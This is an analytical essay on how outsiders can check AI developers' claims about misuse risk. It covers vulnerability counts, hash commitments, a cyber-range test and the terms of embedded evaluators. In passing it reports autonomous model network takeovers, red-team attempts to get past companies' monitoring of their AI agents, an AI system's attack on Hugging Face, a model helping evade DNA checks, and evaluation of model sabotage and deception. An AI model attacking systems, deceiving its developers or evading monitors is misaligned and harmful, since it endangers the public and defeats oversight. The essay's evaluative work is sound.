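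Ten days after the launch, a commenter on Schneier and Lie's essay wrote that there had been no flood of critical patches and hence there was no evidence for Anthropic's claims. But with a disclosure deadline of 90 days or more, few patches would have appeared by then whether or not the claims were true, so their absence was weak evidence. An absence of patches after the disclosure period would be much stronger evidence.

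### How the estimate held up

Anthropic has since published running counts, so readers can now partly check the April claim. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives those for 2 November. The November column also includes findings by other Claude models.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
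|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The third row comes closest to the rate that Schneier and Lie wanted. Among the findings checked, about 9% were false alarms at first and 6% later. Anthropic cautions that "real" includes bugs a maintainer may decide are not worth fixing, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. Anthropic chose and engaged the six reviewing firms, and it sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the independent check.

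The model was less accurate about severity. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that by May the model had rated 6,202 findings high or critical. Reviewers, some of them from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62.4% of those checked, deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings to get the "close to 3,900" that The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports.

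This seems at first to conflict with the 89% agreement from April and the 88% on the November dashboard, but the figures probably count different sets of findings. The November figure covers 1,868 findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report and that outside firms have reviewed. Findings that reviewers rejected as false or too minor would mostly have dropped out before the comparison, so the 88% describes findings that survived review. An extrapolation needs the 62% rate, which describes how reliable the model's label was before review.

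"Critical" was Claude's least reliable severity rating. Of the 302 findings it rated critical in the November comparison, the outside firms agreed on 170 and lowered 110 to high. Altogether, the firms rated 189 findings critical and 1,222 high. Because most candidates are still unreviewed, these counts make the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws believable, but the firms have so far confirmed far fewer critical flaws than the thousand-plus in the April estimate.

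There is also evidence from the developers of affected software. Anthropic reported in its May update that Mozilla's tests with Mythos Preview had led it to repair 271 flaws in Firefox 150. Opus 4.6 had turned up less than a tenth of that number in Firefox 148. Mozilla was working with Anthropic but had no obvious reason to patch flaws that did not exist.

### Hash commitments

Anthropic admitted in April that some of its claims were hard to verify because it was staying silent about unpatched flaws. To hold itself accountable, it published hash commitments for 15 of the documents it was withholding. A toy example shows how these commitments work.

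Suppose a hotel inspector discovers that the door of room 214 opens without a key. She wants to prove later that she knew this today, without revealing the flaw to thieves.

1. She writes down "The door of room 214 opens without a key."
2. She adds a random string to the end, such as "k7Qz91xw".
3. She runs the whole line through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Say the code begins 5e0c. She pins it to the noticeboard.
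4. After the locksmith has repaired the door, she publishes the sentence and the random string.
5. Any guest can run them through the same function. If the result is the code on the noticeboard, she wrote exactly that line before she posted the code.

The procedure works because nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the code or to find two texts with the same code. Changing "214" to "215" would produce a completely different code. The random string is needed because the sentence is easy to guess. Without it, a thief could compute the code for the same sentence with each room number in the hotel until one matched. The string matters less for a long technical report, which is much harder to guess.

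A matching code proves that the text existed by the time the code became public and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. The inspector might have tried the wrong door. Carlini and colleagues likewise wrote that the files behind their own codes "could be empty". A code also doesn't show how serious a flaw is or how many others there are.

Someone could also abuse the method by committing to a hundred guesses and later revealing only the three that came true. The defence is to publish every code in one place and keep the failures visible. Anthropic's dashboard does this fairly well. Its ledger lists each code from the start, and any finding that Anthropic withdraws stays listed, marked "withdrawn". The ledger hides the name of the affected software until the disclosure period ends.

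Anthropic says that the "date committed" in the ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code. A copy of the page saved by someone outside Anthropic is therefore better proof of timing.

By 2 November the ledger held 7,349 codes, and Anthropic had opened about 100 of these commitments, a little over 1%. That count comes from the dashboard, which listed 95 public CVE records and a partly overlapping set of advisories on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code. Ten of the 95 CVE records are rated critical and eight low. One of the critical records, which anyone can now look up, concerns a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* had mentioned this flaw earlier in the year, when wolfSSL had a patch but Anthropic was still withholding the technical details.

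These 100 findings are good evidence that Anthropic was not bluffing about them. They are weaker evidence about the other 7,200 or so, because findings become public first when maintainers respond, and maintainers probably respond faster to reports that are clearly right.

Anthropic promised to replace each of the 15 codes in the April post with the document it was computed from, within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The version edited on 9 April shows only the codes. One of them stands for a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, a program that lets one computer host several separate ones. The dashboard now lists a flaw with a similar description in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor. It may well be the same flaw, but a reader could confirm this only by running the released document through the hash function and getting the April code.

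### When the secret gets out early

In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. They used AI models that OpenAI had made available to open-source projects. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that OpenAI, the security company Wiz and others verified the flaws. Everyone involved tried to keep quiet until the patches were ready, because current models can quickly turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack.

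*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the news leaked a day before the planned release. PHP issued the patches on 21 October. Companies around the world rushed to install them, and many sites had gone offline beforehand to be safe. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the patches came out.

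Attackers may have known of at least one flaw before the leak. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, about three days before the leak became public. Either someone had talked earlier or an attacker had found a flaw independently. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The August discovery date fits that view, but an attacker who had known for longer would probably have kept it secret.

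The PHP case is a strong argument for secrecy before a patch. It also shows that a secret is fragile when many people have to share it, and that an attacker may need little information. Someone who hears only that PHP has a critical flaw knows which program to search and can set a model to work on it, which closely fits Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard. This is a good reason for Anthropic to hide the names of affected projects, even though doing so makes the ledger less informative.

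There is also a case for secrecy for a while after the patch is released, since millions of users may not have installed it. But secrecy probably protects them less than it used to. The patch reveals much about the flaw, and Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview build working attacks from just a flaw's CVE number and the code change that repaired it, a job they say has historically taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

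### A test with no patch to wait for

Other cyber claims concern what a model can do in a test, and no maintainer will later confirm them. The most striking so far appeared on 1 December 2026 in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. The designers left a weak route for models to find in the institute's earlier networks, but not in this one.

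The institute spent five months building the hardened cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the technical report. The network has three separately run parts, for corporate work, management and research, with protections such as encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors for malicious activity. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without any login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research part without help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

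Many reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also warns against comparing the five-hour run with the five months it took to build the network, since building a test and passing it are different jobs.

Twelve successes out of twelve imply that the model would probably succeed more than about 78% of the time on this network. More runs would sharpen that number, but would not tell anyone how the model would do on a different network, and the institute stated plainly how this one differed from a real company's:

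- Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- The testers had switched off one Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, which means fewer ways in but also less to search through.
- A mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected internal services directly, much as if an attacker had already got a foothold.

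The model also had its cyber safeguards off. The institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The public version has the safeguards on, and OpenAI offers a more permissive one only to approved security users.

Some of these limits may make the result look too weak. The institute calls it "a floor, not a ceiling" because more money, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The router mistake matters for the claim that the models can break in from outside. But if it gave all three models the same advantage, it can't easily explain why two always succeeded and the third always failed.

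By the criteria used earlier for model reports, Zero Energy is described but not repeatable. Outsiders can read its design, goal, costs and a long list of faults, and they can build a similar network and try a released model on it. Repeating it exactly would require the institute's network and the pre-release model without its safeguards, which OpenAI does not offer the public. The institute says the models carried out original security research along the way. If they found unknown flaws in the network's commercial software, later patches could confirm part of the institute's account.

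A careful reader can accept the fairly narrow claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, can take over a small, well-built but unguarded network on its own once it has some access to the inside. The institute says this supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the model's cyber abilities. It plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy. The next version will test starting from outside the network separately from starting with a foothold, which should show how much the router mistake helped.

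## Relying on evaluators who have seen the evidence

The AI Security Institute could describe its Zero Energy test at length because it had built the test itself. When the misuse findings belong to a company, usually the only outsiders who see the material are people the company has let in, and the public gets their attestation, a statement of what the material supports. Although readers can't check the underlying evidence, they can check a good deal about the evaluators and the terms they worked under.

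### What an attestation can replace

STREAM, the checklist for model reports, accepts an attestation in place of a detail that a developer considers too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, which may have tested either recall or planning, would have been a good candidate for an attestation. An independent virologist could have read all 33 and reported how many required planning, whether the marking scheme was sound and whether Anthropic had scored the answers correctly, without publishing any of the questions. A statement that the test was "rigorous" would have helped much less, because readers could not have told which missing detail it covered.

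Anyone who accepts an attestation is still trusting somebody. It improves on the developer's word only if the attester is competent, has seen enough, and has less reason to shade the account. Six questions help to decide:

1. What did the evaluator see?
2. Who chose it, and who paid it?
3. Did it test anything itself, or only read what the company supplied?
4. Who could cut its text?
5. May it tell readers that the cuts mattered?
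6. Could it report that the company had refused it access?

Half of the questions concern publication because an evaluator may learn a great deal and be unable to report it. Cuts to a report do limited damage if readers know about them, but if the evaluator may not mention them, readers can't tell a heavily edited report from a complete one.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speedup comes from using AI to do the research. The assessment is a good test of the six questions, even though it isn't evidence about misuse, because Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

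Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

| Question | METR's November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|
| What it saw | Benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training compute, headcount and AI use, forecasts for a future model, and the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report |
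| Who chose and paid | Anthropic granted the access. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge |
| Tested or read | It made its own analysis of data that Anthropic supplied |
| Who could cut | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| Whether it may say that cuts mattered | Yes, and it did |
| Whether it could report a refusal | Its redaction summary covers cuts to the text, not requests that Anthropic turned down |

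In a short redaction summary at the top of the assessment, METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so a reader can see what evidence is missing for each conclusion. This method is limited because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR stated, however, that it had described every cut important to its conclusions, either in the table or in the text.

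Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other AI developers, which is a commercial reason. Anthropic might answer that faster rivals make AI more dangerous for everyone, but that argument would justify withholding almost anything a company knows about training its models, so it can't show that a particular redaction was necessary.

Part of the assessment rests on published evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Progress on the index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every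 developer's models gave 1.4. METR published all of these figures, so a sceptic can see that the measurement is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

Readers have to take METR's view of what comes next much more on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. He took METR to be implying that its hidden case was stronger than its published one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so readers are trusting METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

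### When the private version is less certain

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

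The public sentence fairly reported the central estimate but left out the doubt, which mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

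A developer could do the same with a biological or cyber finding. If its private estimate were just under a danger threshold, "below the threshold" would be true but misleading. Outsiders can't tell this from the published text, so comparing the published and private versions is one of the most useful things an attester can do. An attestation is more valuable if the evaluator says it made this comparison.

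### How METR's other reviews compare

METR has attested to Anthropic's claims several times since 2025, on terms that varied a good deal.

METR saw unredacted text when it reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly work against the people using it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and summarized the redactions made for the public version (METR, 2026). An evaluator with both texts can judge whether the missing passages would have changed a reader's mind.

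In its May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support it. METR considered the staff survey too small and its questions too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

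METR had much less evidence in September 2026, when it assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a small number of tests itself, with ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed these terms in a note on independence, so a careful reader will treat the summary as an informed reading of Anthropic's data and not as a full test. Someone who read only a press report that "METR evaluated the model" would not know this.

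METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, a stronger assurance than it could give in November. But companies could withdraw from the exercise silently, so readers can't tell whether others began and then left because they disliked what METR was finding. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is, as happens when a drug company publishes only its successful trials. A summary of the redactions can't correct this bias.

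### The argument over publication rights

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. METR's team at Anthropic is the leading example.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. This misses dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally, and dangers that depend on the company's procedures, such as gaps in its monitoring. Apollo is mostly concerned with models that escape human control, but its point about procedures also applies to misuse. Anthropic's biological filters were missing from about 133 million exchanges with contract workers. Nobody could have discovered that by testing the model the public uses, but an evaluator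 who could see which traffic passed through the filters might have.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the discussions, who declined to be named.

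According to Reuters, the companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. This happened in METR's November assessment. Rivals would want data on training compute, which is also central to judging how fast Anthropic is moving.

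The worry about leaks is realistic. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several companies is an attractive target, and a leak of misuse evidence would be worse than a leak of trade secrets.

#### Anthropic's terms

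Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

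Both statements are true, and METR's November assessment shows their combined effect. Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, but removed most of the evidence for METR's view of the risk. Even when a developer cannot veto an evaluator's conclusion, a right to redact lets it decide how much of the reasoning the public can examine.

Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Of these evaluators, SecureBio has the expertise in biological weapons, so the more restricted terms are the relevant ones for judging misuse risk.

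#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four outside groups.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
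| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are any good |

OpenAI chose to begin with the behaviour of the models themselves, so none of these projects is about people using models to make weapons or break into computers. Outside assessors now work inside OpenAI, but that does not mean they have checked its biological or cyber claims.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months, and calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the deal. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main provisions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential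 information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess. These are good terms on the fifth and sixth questions.

The rule about conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation too, although here the company is vouching for its own employee's remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Disclosing the refusal is much better than silence, but a company could still keep an awkward remark out of print by declining to confirm it.

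In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that nobody could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule will probably make employees hesitate to share bad news about the company.

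OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because it was voluntary, but judged that it did not meet Altman's promise.

A project's length and purpose matter as much as the evaluators' job title, because "embedded" refers only to where they worked. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work.

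### Government testers

Companies don't choose or pay government institutes, so these institutes start with better answers to the second question than any private evaluator. UK AISI and CAISI also test models themselves, and CAISI can do so in classified settings. They are the evaluators most likely to be able to check a withheld biological finding against secret intelligence.

But an institute that tests by agreement needs the developer's consent to see a model before release. Reports appeared in September 2026 that models had not gone to UK AISI for testing. At least one developer was granting early access by November, since the institute ran its Zero Energy test on a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute plans to run the test on other companies' models, but it could do so after release with ordinary customer access, so the plan is weak evidence of who is granting early access. Whether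 the law should require developers to submit to outside evaluation is a separate question.

Governments can also withhold findings without explaining why. CAISI reportedly received instructions to stop publishing its findings in mid-2026, and an evaluator under such an order cannot attach a summary of redactions if it publishes no report. If a reader finds no government assessment of a new model, the developer may not have submitted it, the institute may have tested it and found nothing of note, or the institute may have found something alarming and told only ministers. The lack of an assessment is not evidence for one of these explanations over the others. A public register of which models an institute had tested, and when, would remove much of the doubt without revealing any results.

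### Evidence or verdicts

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside evaluators should aim to publish evidence and not just judgements. She was writing about loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems escape human direction.

She argues that auditors can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what accounts should contain, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies' safety claims are also mostly too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute. So she thinks third parties should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, as scientists do. Outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should be able to read a report and form their own view of the hard scientific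 questions without having to trust the evaluators' judgement.

She expects three benefits. Companies would learn in detail what their competitors do about safety, which is legally and socially difficult for them to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain far less from speed, could help set standards. And the public could judge the evaluators' work, because an evaluator that has to show its evidence and methods can't easily hide a careless or overly friendly investigation.

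The companies respond that much of the evidence cannot safely be made public. Anthropic wrote that some information relevant to its safety work "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Its alternative is to let evaluators see this information and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The reply is much stronger for misuse than for Cotra's subject. Few details of how a company monitors its own AI agents would help somebody make a virus, but the transcript of a successful biological test might. Most of her argument applies to misuse too, because an evaluator who has to hide the transcript can still publish the sample size, the comparison group and how often the graders disagreed. Her third benefit is more valuable for misuse, because readers have fewer other ways to catch a poor evaluator when the central documents are secret.

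Cotra accepted that evaluators would never publish everything. METR had recently investigated an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra thought careful readers could interpret that report about as well as she could. METR's November assessment, six weeks after her essay, could not meet this demanding standard.

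### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An attestation is more reassuring if the company also fixes the problems the evaluator finds. For example, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio had caught helping to evade DNA checks. METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report to address the criticisms in the May review. METR's list of publications also includes two three-week attempts to get past companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents. The first was at Anthropic in March 2026, and the second was at OpenAI in October, with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exposed new vulnerabilities, which the companies have good reason to fix.

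These changes were easy for the companies to make, in each case a different model version, some rewritten paragraphs or a patched monitoring system. Bigger concessions seem to need more than a report. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that they had slowed some training to improve safety, but they did so after a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. It is unknown whether a company would delay a profitable model because an evaluator it had invited thought the model too helpful to bomb-makers, and the evaluator would be under the most pressure in that case. Candid reviews from a period when everyone agreed that the risks were low are only partial evidence of how candid the next one will be.

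### Choosing between evaluators who disagree

Evaluators will sometimes contradict a company or each other, and a judge or regulator may have to side with one without understanding the evidence. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, identifies five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts.

A novice often can't judge the premises of an expert's argument, but can notice when only one of two experts answers the other's objections. Redaction makes this test much less reliable, because an expert may have a good answer and be forbidden to give it. The test still works in the dispute over "not yet by a factor of 2". METR gave a number, 1.97, and quoted Anthropic's own private doubts, and anyone can see that these are relevant to the public statement.

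Goldman's main point about agreement among experts is that the number who agree matters only so far as they reached their views independently. If a hundred followers would believe whatever their teacher told them, their agreement adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. Several METR staff who examined the same files at Anthropic are closer to one witness than to several. The four groups at OpenAI are examining different things, so they can't corroborate each other. The organisations also have ties to one another, since METR works with UK AISI and has worked with most of the large developers.

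Appraisals by people who can judge experts include qualifications, professional reputation and peer review. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's arrangement, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Access through company laptops does not by itself make six people good at spotting weapons work. Judging a biological claim takes knowledge of virology and experience of weapons programmes, which an evaluator of AI research may lack.

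An expert with something to gain from an answer deserves less trust, other things being equal. METR is fairly well placed. It took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. But it depends on companies for access and gets free use of their models. A group whose purpose is to warn about AI might also lean towards alarm. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and a finding that goes against what the evaluator expected deserves extra weight. Goodfire is less well placed, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which speaks well of it, but assessing a possible buyer is still awkward.

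Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. A layman can't judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when she makes it, but he can see on the day whether she was right. Outsiders will eventually be able to check some attested claims in the same way. METR's estimate of progress draws on scores from models that Anthropic had not released, and as the company releases them, outsiders can run published benchmarks and see whether the scores were about right. The cyber findings that software makers have since patched are already part of a track record. Biological claims will seldom get such a test, because nobody can ethically check whether a beginner could make the weapon, and an absence of attacks could mean either that the alarm was false or that the safeguards worked.

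The five kinds of evidence can conflict, and Goldman offered no formula for combining them. For withheld misuse evidence, interests and track record are usually the most informative, because readers can examine both without seeing the withheld material. Agreement is the easiest to overrate. When a company announces that several outside groups have reviewed a model, it helps to ask whether at least two of them, chosen separately, examined the same question and reached the same answer.

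## Deciding how far to believe a developer's finding

For many findings, no outsider has seen the evidence, or the only one who has cannot discuss it, so the reader has only the developer's word. How far to believe the claim depends on how likely it was to begin with and how likely the developer would have been to say the same thing if it were false.

### What a developer gains from each claim

Developers have a reason to call their models safe, since a worrying result brings delay and expense. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a powerful industry facing regulation benefits from making the evidence less clear, because doubt delays action. It gives the example of an article by 17 writers that called for science- and evidence-based AI policy. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of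 AI research, and others had co-founded AI firms.

A company may also gain from calling its model powerful. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system sounds worth paying for, which is why Tom's Hardware called Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview a sales pitch. Public alarm may lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals more than the company itself.

| Statement | What the developer may gain | What it may lose |
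|---|---|---|
| The model is below the danger threshold | An earlier release and cheaper safeguards | Little, unless someone proves it wrong |
| We could not rule out danger | A reputation for care, and a hint that the model is strong | The cost of safeguards, and customers who dislike refusals |
| The model is too capable for general release | Publicity, and an argument for regulating rivals | Sales to everyone it turns away |
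| Our safeguards failed | Some credit for candour | Customers' trust, and perhaps a lawsuit |

A developer can present a finding in a way that serves its interests without changing any numbers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, points out that a company can seem more credible by overstating its certainty or protect itself by understating it. Saying that it "could not rule out" a risk can help a company look either careful or strong.

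### The regulatory capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, is the most prominent person to accuse AI developers of seeking it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and let the government block training or releases. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks called the proposal obvious regulatory capture, saying the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and startups cannot.

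If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion and all of the revenue at a startup that brings in $20 million. Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would cover any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and Sacks expected that threshold to catch much smaller companies eventually. In September he went further, suggesting that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off new calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

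Some critics who favour regulation also distrust the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought it foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Only Sacks's argument gives a reason to doubt that the danger is real. Karpf and Noah object to who writes the rules, and their objection would hold even if every alarming finding were true.

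Defenders of the companies reply that the companies would have to follow the rules they propose. VandeHei and Allen observe that businesses have usually fought limits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are begging for them. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a rule that burdens a company can still help it by burdening its rivals more. Asking for rules also commits a company to little until someone enacts them, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was no new law.

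A better reply is that a rule that burdens startups may be addressing a real risk. Safety advocates have long argued that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Sacks also has interests of his own, since he made his career as a technology investor and his argument favours the kind of company such investors fund.

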